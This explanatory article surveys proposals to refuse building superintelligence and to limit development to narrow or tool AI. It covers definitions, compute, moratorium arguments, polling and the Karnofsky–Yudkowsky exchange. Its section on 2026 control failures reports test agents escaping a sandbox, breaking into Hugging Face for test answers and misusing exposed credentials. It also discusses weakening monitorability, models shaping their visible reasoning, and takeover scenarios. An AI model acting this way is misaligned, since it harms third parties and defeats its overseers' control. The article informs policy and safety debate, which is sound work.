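# Refusing to Build Superintelligence and Limiting Development to Narrow AI

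## What narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence mean

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to. Researchers have no proven method for controlling a system so much more capable than they are. Developers can build superintelligence and try to control it, or they can refrain from building it, either voluntarily or because governments forbid it. People who favour refraining usually want developers to keep working on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

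Whether that proposal makes sense depends partly on what the words cover, and people use them loosely.

### The main terms

Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot write a letter or play chess. General-purpose AI is competent at a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude can each translate, write computer programs and answer questions about tax. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes the shift from narrow to general-purpose AI. Earlier systems often needed extra training for each new task, while newer ones can often do tasks that nobody has adapted them for.

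Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. By that definition it does not exist yet, since today's strongest models beat experts at some tasks but remain well behind people at others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001.

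The phrase "matches people" in the definition is hard to apply because people differ. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers would still want further scrutiny of such a system, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They also find large gaps in the existing tests, for example in attention and learning, so there is no agreed way to measure how far a given model is from AGI.

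Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI, and no example exists. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom has also used a looser definition, discussed by Wilks (2019) in a Gresham College lecture, which requires only that the system greatly outperform the best human minds in "many very general cognitive domains". An AI far better than any person at mathematics, programming and the natural sciences, but clumsy at negotiation, might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

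An agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts with little human direction. Examples include a Waymo self-driving car and a language model that can operate a computer by itself to complete a task. Older definitions are much broader. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions, starting with one from a 1995 textbook that counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, which would include a thermostat. The later definitions in the list add planning and the pursuit of a goal over an extended period without anyone specifying the behaviour in advance.

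### Generality, autonomy and level of capability

The terms narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence mix three properties that can vary separately: how many kinds of tasks a system can do, how much it acts without supervision, and how well it performs.

The chess engine Stockfish shows the difference between narrow AI and superintelligence, because it plays far better than any human champion but can only play chess. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this distinction in a grid that grades AI performance, with one column for narrow systems and one for general systems. The grades include "competent" (at least level with the median skilled adult), "virtuoso" (the 99th percentile) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid. At the superhuman grade, the narrow column contains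 Stockfish, AlphaFold and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. The general column contains artificial superintelligence, marked "not yet achieved".

The grades are rough. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, as superhuman, while the grid puts it one step lower, at virtuoso. A superhuman system can also have weaknesses. One commenter on the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points to composed chess problems a couple of hundred moves deep. A person can see the solution because every move is forced, but an engine fails to find it among the branching possibilities.

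Bostrom uses the term "domain-specific" superintelligence for AI that vastly surpasses people in one area and is useless outside it. Erler and Müller give two examples, AlphaZero and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The idea is important for the proposal to build only narrow AI, because the proposal would not limit how well a system performs in its own area. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, and the proposal would also allow a system that designs proteins better than every biochemist alive, so long as it did little else.

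Autonomy is separate from generality, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each on a scale from 0 to 5. A system at 0 for autonomy can act only as a person dictates, and a system at 5 performs all tasks without oversight. They adapted this scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. On the generality scale, a system at 1 has mastered a single task, such as one game, and a system at 5 can do every cognitive task that people can. They scored four systems on these scales.

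| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four systems in the table, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than the car and the least autonomous of the four. This pattern does not depend on the exact scores, which are the researchers' judgements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the field still needs proper ways to measure these properties. The two language models date from 2022 and 2024, and their successors work unsupervised for much longer.

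Autonomy is also easier to change than generality. A developer can make a chat-only language model much more autonomous by connecting it to a web browser and other programs, without changing the model itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing a system each time someone deploys it in a new way. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, defines full AGI as the combination of high levels of all three properties, and he bases a policy on that definition.

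### The word "superintelligence" in US government documents

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that US documents would make the change because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Walker (2026) pointed out in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that the word already referred to intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea.

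A week later Trump signed an executive order to make the change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it under the heading "ushering in super intelligence". The law firm Wiley's client alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), sets out the terms. Federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The order defines SI as federal law already defines AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. That period ended on 28 November.

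Under the order's definition, a spam filter counts as "super intelligence". A federal report that promotes "SI" may therefore be about weather forecasting and may not address whether anyone should build AI that is generally more capable than people. Researchers, campaigners and the sponsors of bills against superintelligence use the term in its technical sense and normally write it as one word.

### Training a model and running it

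Many proposals to limit AI refer to the computing that goes into it. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for doing arithmetic with them. A computer takes text or another input, does a series of multiplications and additions using the weights, and produces an output.

A language model starts with random weights and produces nonsense. To train it, developers give it a passage of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They compare the prediction with the actual next token, calculate what small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and make all those changes at once. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Developers freeze the weights when training ends, so running the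 finished model, which is called inference, does not change them.

This work is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have decimal points. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, while the FLOP per second that chip makers also quote is a speed. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, and inference takes about 2. Training takes more because it also calculates corrections to the weights, which requires about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction.

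Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Its training compute is

6 × (100 billion) × (10 trillion) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An answer of 1,000 tokens from the finished model takes

2 × (100 billion) × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

So the training run involves as much arithmetic as 30 billion answers. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could do the arithmetic for one answer in half a second, although in practice the answer takes longer because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The same chip would need about 475 years to train the model, so developers use about 10,000 chips at once and finish in 17 days. To run one copy, they need only enough chips to hold the weights, which come to 200 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single server.

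A company with many millions of users runs many copies of a model and can spend about as much on inference as on training. Models that reason at length before answering also use far more computing per question. But training a leading model takes a large data centre, while running one copy doesn't, so anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without the expense of training it. For that reason, most limits on computing apply to training, although Aguirre wants hard caps on operation as well. A FLOP count also doesn't measure the breadth of a model's abilities, since a protein predictor and a chatbot can have the same training compute.

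### A ban, a moratorium, a slowdown and a limit on kind

People who want to restrain AI ask for different things, often in similar words. A permanent ban makes it illegal to build something, with no end date or condition for lifting the ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill came amid calls from industry and government for a pause, which is a different demand.

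A moratorium is a pause that lasts until stated conditions are met. Its effect depends almost entirely on those conditions. It is a short delay if developers can satisfy them in two years, but it may be hard to tell from a ban if nobody knows how to satisfy them.

Governments could slow AI development without banning any type of system, for example by capping the yearly growth in training compute or requiring a waiting period between generations of models. Developers would still build the same systems, but later, which would give researchers more time to work on safety.

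Restricting development to narrow AI limits the kind of AI that developers can make, but lets them work as fast as they like within that limit.

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with ten times the compute of its last one, and expects it to fall well short of superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would allow the project. A moratorium on the most advanced models would stop it until the conditions were met, and a slowdown might delay it by a year. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would forbid it, because a language model is general-purpose even if it is far from superintelligence.

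Refusing to build superintelligence and building only narrow AI are separate commitments. Someone who refuses to build superintelligence still has to decide what to do about the general-purpose AI that people already use, which falls between the two. Proposals can also combine several policies. Aguirre would limit the kind of AI that developers build, but part of that limit is a moratorium, because he leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems later, once people have "the scientific understanding and governance capacity to do so safely".

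## The case for refusing to build superintelligence

The argument against building superintelligence fits in a few lines.

1. Nobody can yet reliably align or control an AI system far more capable than people.
2. If somebody built such a system anyway, people might never be able to undo the damage.
3. People should not take a risk like that if they can wait.
4. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence until someone can reliably align or control it.

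Aligning a system means making its aims match what its makers or users intend. Controlling it means being able to direct, correct and stop it, whatever its aims are.

Few specialists think anyone can do this today. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot guarantee how even current systems will behave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Training adjusts a model's weights automatically, and nobody can read the model's aims from the weights or set a goal by editing them. Developers also struggle with easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers the developers have tried to block, and models sometimes cheat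 on tasks or lie to the people they work for.

The damage might be permanent because a system far more capable than people could stop them from switching it off. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that humanity would probably survive the other large risks from AI, such as engineered pandemics and wars. If an AI permanently took power from people, however, they could not try again. It might kill everyone to prevent them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

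Whether to wait is partly a moral judgement. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice useful technology, cost investors money and give up the US lead in AI. They still consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. People who want to build superintelligence answer that delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a cure arrives.

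The 10% is a guess, because nobody has the data to calculate such a number. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task, but the median answer was 5%. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has said 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The argument for waiting requires only that the risk be more than tiny, so someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has little reason to accept the argument.

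Three groups defend refusing to build superintelligence for different reasons, and they disagree about what would have to change before anyone could build it safely.

### Extinction under present methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence made "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone.

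Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train models instead of designing them. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and the aims behind that behaviour may not be the ones the developers intended. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI could likewise acquire aims that fit its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has more options. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without interference from people, and a superintelligence would be able to get both.

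Engineers normally discover such faults by watching things fail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI engineers can only practise on systems too weak to take over, and that their method then has to work the first time they use it on a system that could. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left.

Many researchers accept that a trained system's aims will differ somewhat from the intended ones, but not that this would kill everyone. Unlike evolution, which had no plan and could not inspect its results, developers can examine a model, train it on descriptions of the conduct they want and correct it when it goes wrong. Today's models mostly do as people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by this, because a model too weak to seize power might behave well whether or not its aims were right. That is a fair point, but it makes their prediction very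 hard to test in advance. The case for the policy does not depend on their near-certainty, however, and MIRI's draft agreement argues for it on the basis of a 10% risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence because researchers don't know how to give an AI the aims they want. This objection would no longer apply if researchers learned how.

### Control as impossible in principle

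Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that no amount of further research will enable anyone to control a superintelligence indefinitely.

Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement gives people both full safety and full control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that follows orders to the letter would stop in the middle of the motorway. One with some common sense would pull over first. One that understands the passenger better would guess that they need a toilet and drive to a service station, and one that makes the decision entirely by itself would drive to the gym because the exercise would do them good. At each step, the passenger becomes safer but has less control. But people accept similar compromises with doctors and pilots, so the argument alone does not show that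 every compromise with a superintelligence would be a disaster.

He also relies on formal results about the limits of what computers can work out. The best known in this area comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. The paper starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

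Suppose that someone had a perfect safety checker, which could take any program and say whether running it would harm people. Choose any harmless program P and input x, and write a new program Q with two instructions:

Run P on x. When P stops, harm someone.

If P never stops, Q never reaches its second instruction. So

Q harms someone if, and only if, P stops on x.

The safety checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops. Since P and x could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so a perfect safety checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence would require such a checker, because a superintelligence could run any program.

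The proof is correct, but it shows only that no method can judge every program, and developers need to judge just one. Some programs are easy to judge despite the halting problem. A program that only prints "hello", for example, will stop. Developers could also use a checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but this would be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

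Some properties of a system can be proved even if it can run any program. For example, researchers in Australia have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, stops the programs it runs from tampering with one another's memory without permission. The proof holds for any program, assuming the hardware works correctly.

A large AI model is harder to verify than seL4 because people wrote seL4's roughly 9,000 lines of code with a proof in mind, while nobody wrote the model's hundreds of billions of weights. Researchers also have no mathematical definition of harm to people to put into a proof. These obstacles are serious and may last for decades, but the theorem does not show that they are permanent. Yampolskiy's more modest claim is stronger. He argues that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence should first show that controlling it is possible, and that nobody has done so.

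### Loss of power to aligned systems

Anthony Aguirre would object even if alignment worked. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that companies and governments are racing towards AGI because each expects to gain power from it, but that AGI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it".

Part of his reason is that he expects superintelligent systems to operate hundreds of times faster than people. At 200 times human speed, a system would do more than two months of thinking in an eight-hour working day. Its supervisor could read summaries and approve plans, but would not have time to understand what they were approving. A company that insisted on understanding each decision would lose business to one that didn't, and an army that did the same might lose a war. So people could hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they no longer ran anything important.

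Aguirre also warns of dangers that come from people. A handful of companies could use obedient AI to take over most economic activity and then governments. A state that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage might attack first. Alignment would not remove these dangers, since the systems would be doing what their owners wanted.

A critic could reply that an AI aligned with people's wishes would respect their wish to stay in charge. Shareholders, for example, keep some power over far more knowledgeable managers because they can dismiss them. But the power to dismiss works only while shareholders can tell good management from bad, and several owners with obedient AI might still compete in ways they would not have chosen together. The reply is stronger against Aguirre's claim that control would be impossible than against his worry that competition would make people give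 it up. Governments could also address some of his fears, such as the concentration of wealth, with taxes and competition law instead of a ban on superintelligence.

Aguirre therefore asks for institutions able to manage the technology as well as a technical solution, and says humanity as a whole would have to make the decision.

### From relinquishment to the Statement on Superintelligence

The proposal not to build predates today's AI systems. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might all produce things that copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. He expected computers to reach human-level power in about 30 years. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing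 the technologies that were too dangerous and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. The United States had already given up biological weapons, and Joy thought that inspections and an ethical oath for scientists could help extend relinquishment to these technologies.

Joy had begun to worry after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became his main opponent. Kurzweil replied, most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures and wealth, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a ban. He argued that work would continue in secret among the least responsible researchers. He also thought there was no single dangerous invention to give up because these technologies advance through thousands of small steps, most of them harmless and useful.

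Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild. He was less confident about AI, and conceded that no purely technical safeguard would work against a superintelligence because a greater intelligence would get around anything a lesser one devised. He hoped instead that AI would absorb good values from the society that made it.

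In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not ask anyone to stop development, but the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in".

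The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on AI risk, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. CAIS counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the total later passed 70,000.

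The Statement is closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's proposal, because it concerns only one kind of AI system. Its introduction praises "innovative AI tools", and it doesn't mention general-purpose models that fall short of superintelligence. It also doesn't define superintelligence precisely. The introduction describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release sets a much lower threshold, requiring only that it outperform them at most tasks. Kurzweil's point about small steps also applies, since developers could approach either threshold through a series of useful models.

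Stuart Russell, a signatory and the co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that it puts the burden of proof on developers, as the law does with new medicines, but most people would call it a moratorium because developers may not build superintelligence until they meet that burden.

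### Public opinion

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the Statement, released a poll with it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 US adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes everyone who chose an answer other than the fastest possible development. The institute campaigns on this subject, and it gave participants a short description of the technology before asking about it.

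Polls by other organisations in September 2026 also found a wary public. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 US adults, drawn at random from a panel built to represent the country, and 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% expected people to have little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, although people worried much more about others using AI to do harm.

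Support for an outright ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported 68% support for the bill, which would ban superintelligence. But in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, they preferred a temporary ban by 63% to 17%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

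In the same AI Policy Institute poll, 82% said that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. This view is consistent with preferring standards to a ban, because the proposed ban would have stopped every system stronger than today's, including many well short of superintelligence. Most Americans seem to agree with the Statement's safety condition. There is much less evidence that they want to stop AI development in general, and polls of Americans can't show what the rest of the world would accept.

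### Failures of control in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well several models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately left off the safeguards that block such attacks in its products. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they found a way out to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

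A week after its first account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed login details to enter a small number of accounts on other services, in some cases during other tests. It had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach. The AI Security Institute has also reported an incident during its own testing.

The agents were trying to do well on a hacking test and showed no sign of wanting power. But nobody had told them to attack another company, and the people in charge thought the test environment would contain them. The incident supports the claim that developers cannot yet reliably align or control their systems, even models much weaker than a superintelligence.

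However, people caught the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based detection system, and OpenAI's security team also noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in the company's products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI plans stronger isolation, closer monitoring and changes to training. Aviation became safe in much this way, as investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. Developers may be able to make AI safe in the same way if its failures stay small enough to study.

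Detection was slower than it first appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, more than two months before the agents entered Hugging Face. A safeguard would have worked if the company had switched it on, but this offers little reassurance because developers will always need to test what their models can do without it.

Detection may also become harder. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another, checking its actions and reading the reasoning it writes out before acting. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling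 what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had warned in October that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices used to oversee it.

The aviation comparison is reasonable for current models, though the trend in monitoring counts against it. For superintelligence, it depends on whether the lessons from weaker systems carry over. Aircraft designers could learn from crashes because other people were still alive to investigate them, but a superintelligence failure might leave no one to do so.

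### Conditions for lifting a moratorium

Everyone in this debate except Yampolskiy allows that people might one day build superintelligence safely. Their conditions differ.

| Who | What must happen first |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues | A solution to the critical problems of alignment, which may take decades |
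| Aguirre | Scientific understanding, institutions able to manage the technology, and a decision by humanity as a whole |
| Bengio | A scientific account of how to design AI that is incapable of harming people, and a stronger public say |

Public buy-in looks the easiest to measure, since governments could hold a referendum or commission polls, but the Statement doesn't specify which public or how large a majority would be enough. Poll results also depend on the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a centre with mandatory safeguards rather than one with no rules.

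Safety is harder to demonstrate, and simple testing would not be enough. Suppose that a system has a probability p of causing a disaster each time people use it for some large task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of n tasks without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a given level, testers need a clean record long enough that a system at that level would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

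(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

To show that the risk is below one in 10,000 per task, developers would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster. They would have to run these tasks on the superintelligence itself, which the moratorium forbids, and a single failure might be irreversible. Tests on weaker models avoid these problems but may not predict how a stronger model behaves. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

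Nuclear engineers face a version of this difficulty, since nobody could run a new reactor for 30,000 years before approving it. Instead, they calculate the risk for the whole plant from how often each pump and valve fails, which works because they understand the parts. Nobody understands the parts of a large AI model well enough to do the same, so Aguirre's demand for scientific understanding probably has to be met before the Statement's demand for consensus. Without that understanding, experts could agree that a system was safe without good grounds.

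Researchers might someday gain that understanding, or prove useful limits on what a particular system can do. Even then some uncertainty would remain, and someone would have to decide how much was acceptable. Regulators don't require an absolute guarantee that a medicine or aircraft could never harm anyone, and a moratorium that required one for AI would probably never end. A limit on the estimated risk would be easier to meet, provided people trusted the estimate. The Statement sets no such limit and doesn't say who would judge whether the scientists had reached a consensus. MIRI's draft does create a governing council, led at first by the United States and China, so the decision to resume development could fall to the two governments with the most to gain from it.

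## The case for building tools instead

A moratorium on superintelligence could last for decades, and few of its supporters want people to go without better AI for that long. Supporters instead want developers to build tool AI, meaning powerful systems with limited generality, autonomy or both, so that people direct their use. Some designs limit the subjects a system deals with, and others limit its ability to act. Most would allow AI that is neither narrow nor weak.

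### Aguirre's limit on three properties together

Aguirre would forbid developers to combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. They could still build systems with any one of these properties and, with more care, any two. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives to AGI in his essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of the least worrying systems. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but can do little else, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent but only at Go.

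Four familiar systems fit the scheme as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | High | Low | High, at driving |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High, at predicting protein structures |
| Chat model without tools | Low | High | High at many tasks, poor at some |
| AI agent of late 2026 | High | High | High at many tasks, poor at some |

Agents are the hard case for a policy of building only tools. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own route to the answers, and general-purpose models of that kind can also write essays or explain tax law. They fall short of what Aguirre calls full AGI, which would do roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level, but there is no sharp boundary between the two. When he published his essay in March 2025, he described most general-purpose AI as tool-like. He thought this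 was partly by design, but mostly because the models were not yet good enough to be trusted with complicated actions. He also saw companies turning towards agents. Companies now sell them, so his policy would probably mean restricting existing products as well as future ones.

Aguirre's category of tool AI is broader than narrow AI. It includes general-purpose models of about average human ability, and his examples include coding assistants and research tools. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would be much stricter than one that allowed tool AI.

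He also wants developers to build powerful systems out of weaker parts. Suppose a hospital wants help choosing treatments. A language model could turn a doctor's question into a search, a narrow model could predict how a drug would bind to its target, and ordinary software could check the dose. The doctor would see the result of each step. No part would be close to AGI, although the whole might be general and very capable.

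Such a chain has to be reliable at every step. In a footnote, Aguirre takes a task of 20 steps, each of which goes right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task goes right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

Now add a separate checker that catches nine errors in ten, and assume that the system corrects every error it catches. The failure rate per step falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the chance of success becomes

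0.997²⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The improvement depends on the checker failing on different cases from the part it checks. That is doubtful if both are language models trained on much the same text.

If a system does act by itself, Aguirre asks for a guarantee. By this he means a probability of failure, like those nuclear engineers calculate, and a reason to believe the number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers have proved properties of short programs such as seL4, and Keep The Future Human proposes a large US government programme to extend the method, with AI helping to write the proofs. The work would start with the ordinary software around a model and perhaps later cover the model itself.

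The guarantee is the weakest part of the plan. Nobody can supply such a number for a large model today, and a proof that the off switch works would not show that anyone will notice in time that they need to use it. Without the guarantee, a general and highly capable composite system could be as hard to control as the single system it replaces.

Aguirre accepts that tools would bring some benefits later than AGI might, including cures for diseases. He thinks existing scientists with better instruments could achieve most of what people want, and that almost everyone would still share in the benefits of AGI if humanity built it later, though patients who died in the meantime would not. He also acknowledges that tools would be dangerous. Users can strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, so he would restrict the open release of powerful tools. He would also cap computing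 and make developers liable for harm. He calls tools "probably manageable" only while they remain about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky set out an earlier, simpler version of Aguirre's distinction between tools and agents in 2012, when he was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

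Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and the driver is free to choose another. It has no reason to trick the driver, because nothing in the program rewards it for where the driver goes. He described the difference between tools and agents as a difference in the second of two steps:

- A tool works out which action scores highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. It then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
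- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build an AGI that only calculates and reports the result. He distinguished this tool, which would have no aims of its own, from the older idea of an "oracle", which he took to mean an AI that does have aims and that people confine and question.

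Karnofsky had answers to the obvious objections. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. Developers could use a tool to improve itself for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Somebody might still build an agent to gain power over rivals, but a person that reckless would probably ignore the institute's safety research too. Karnofsky strongly preferred tools because he put the chance of catastrophe from an agent above 90%, even if a hundred leading experts had checked its goals, since nobody could test the plan before everything depended on it.

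Eliezer Yudkowsky replied later that year that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English and very hard to turn into a safe program. One difficulty is finding a plan, because a hard problem has far too many possible plans to score one by one. Even Google Maps does not examine every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. A tool that could make such discoveries would have to do original research and write new programs, so it would be much less transparent than a route planner.

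Explaining results to the user is another difficulty. The full explanation of a Deep Blue move is a tree of billions of positions. Likewise, a biologist might be unable to check a claim that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer. The programmers could require explanations that people understand, but then the system would have to model its users and choose what to tell them based on how it would affect their beliefs. If the programmers scored the system on how happy its users ended up, the highest-scoring plan might be to persuade users to take drugs. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds.

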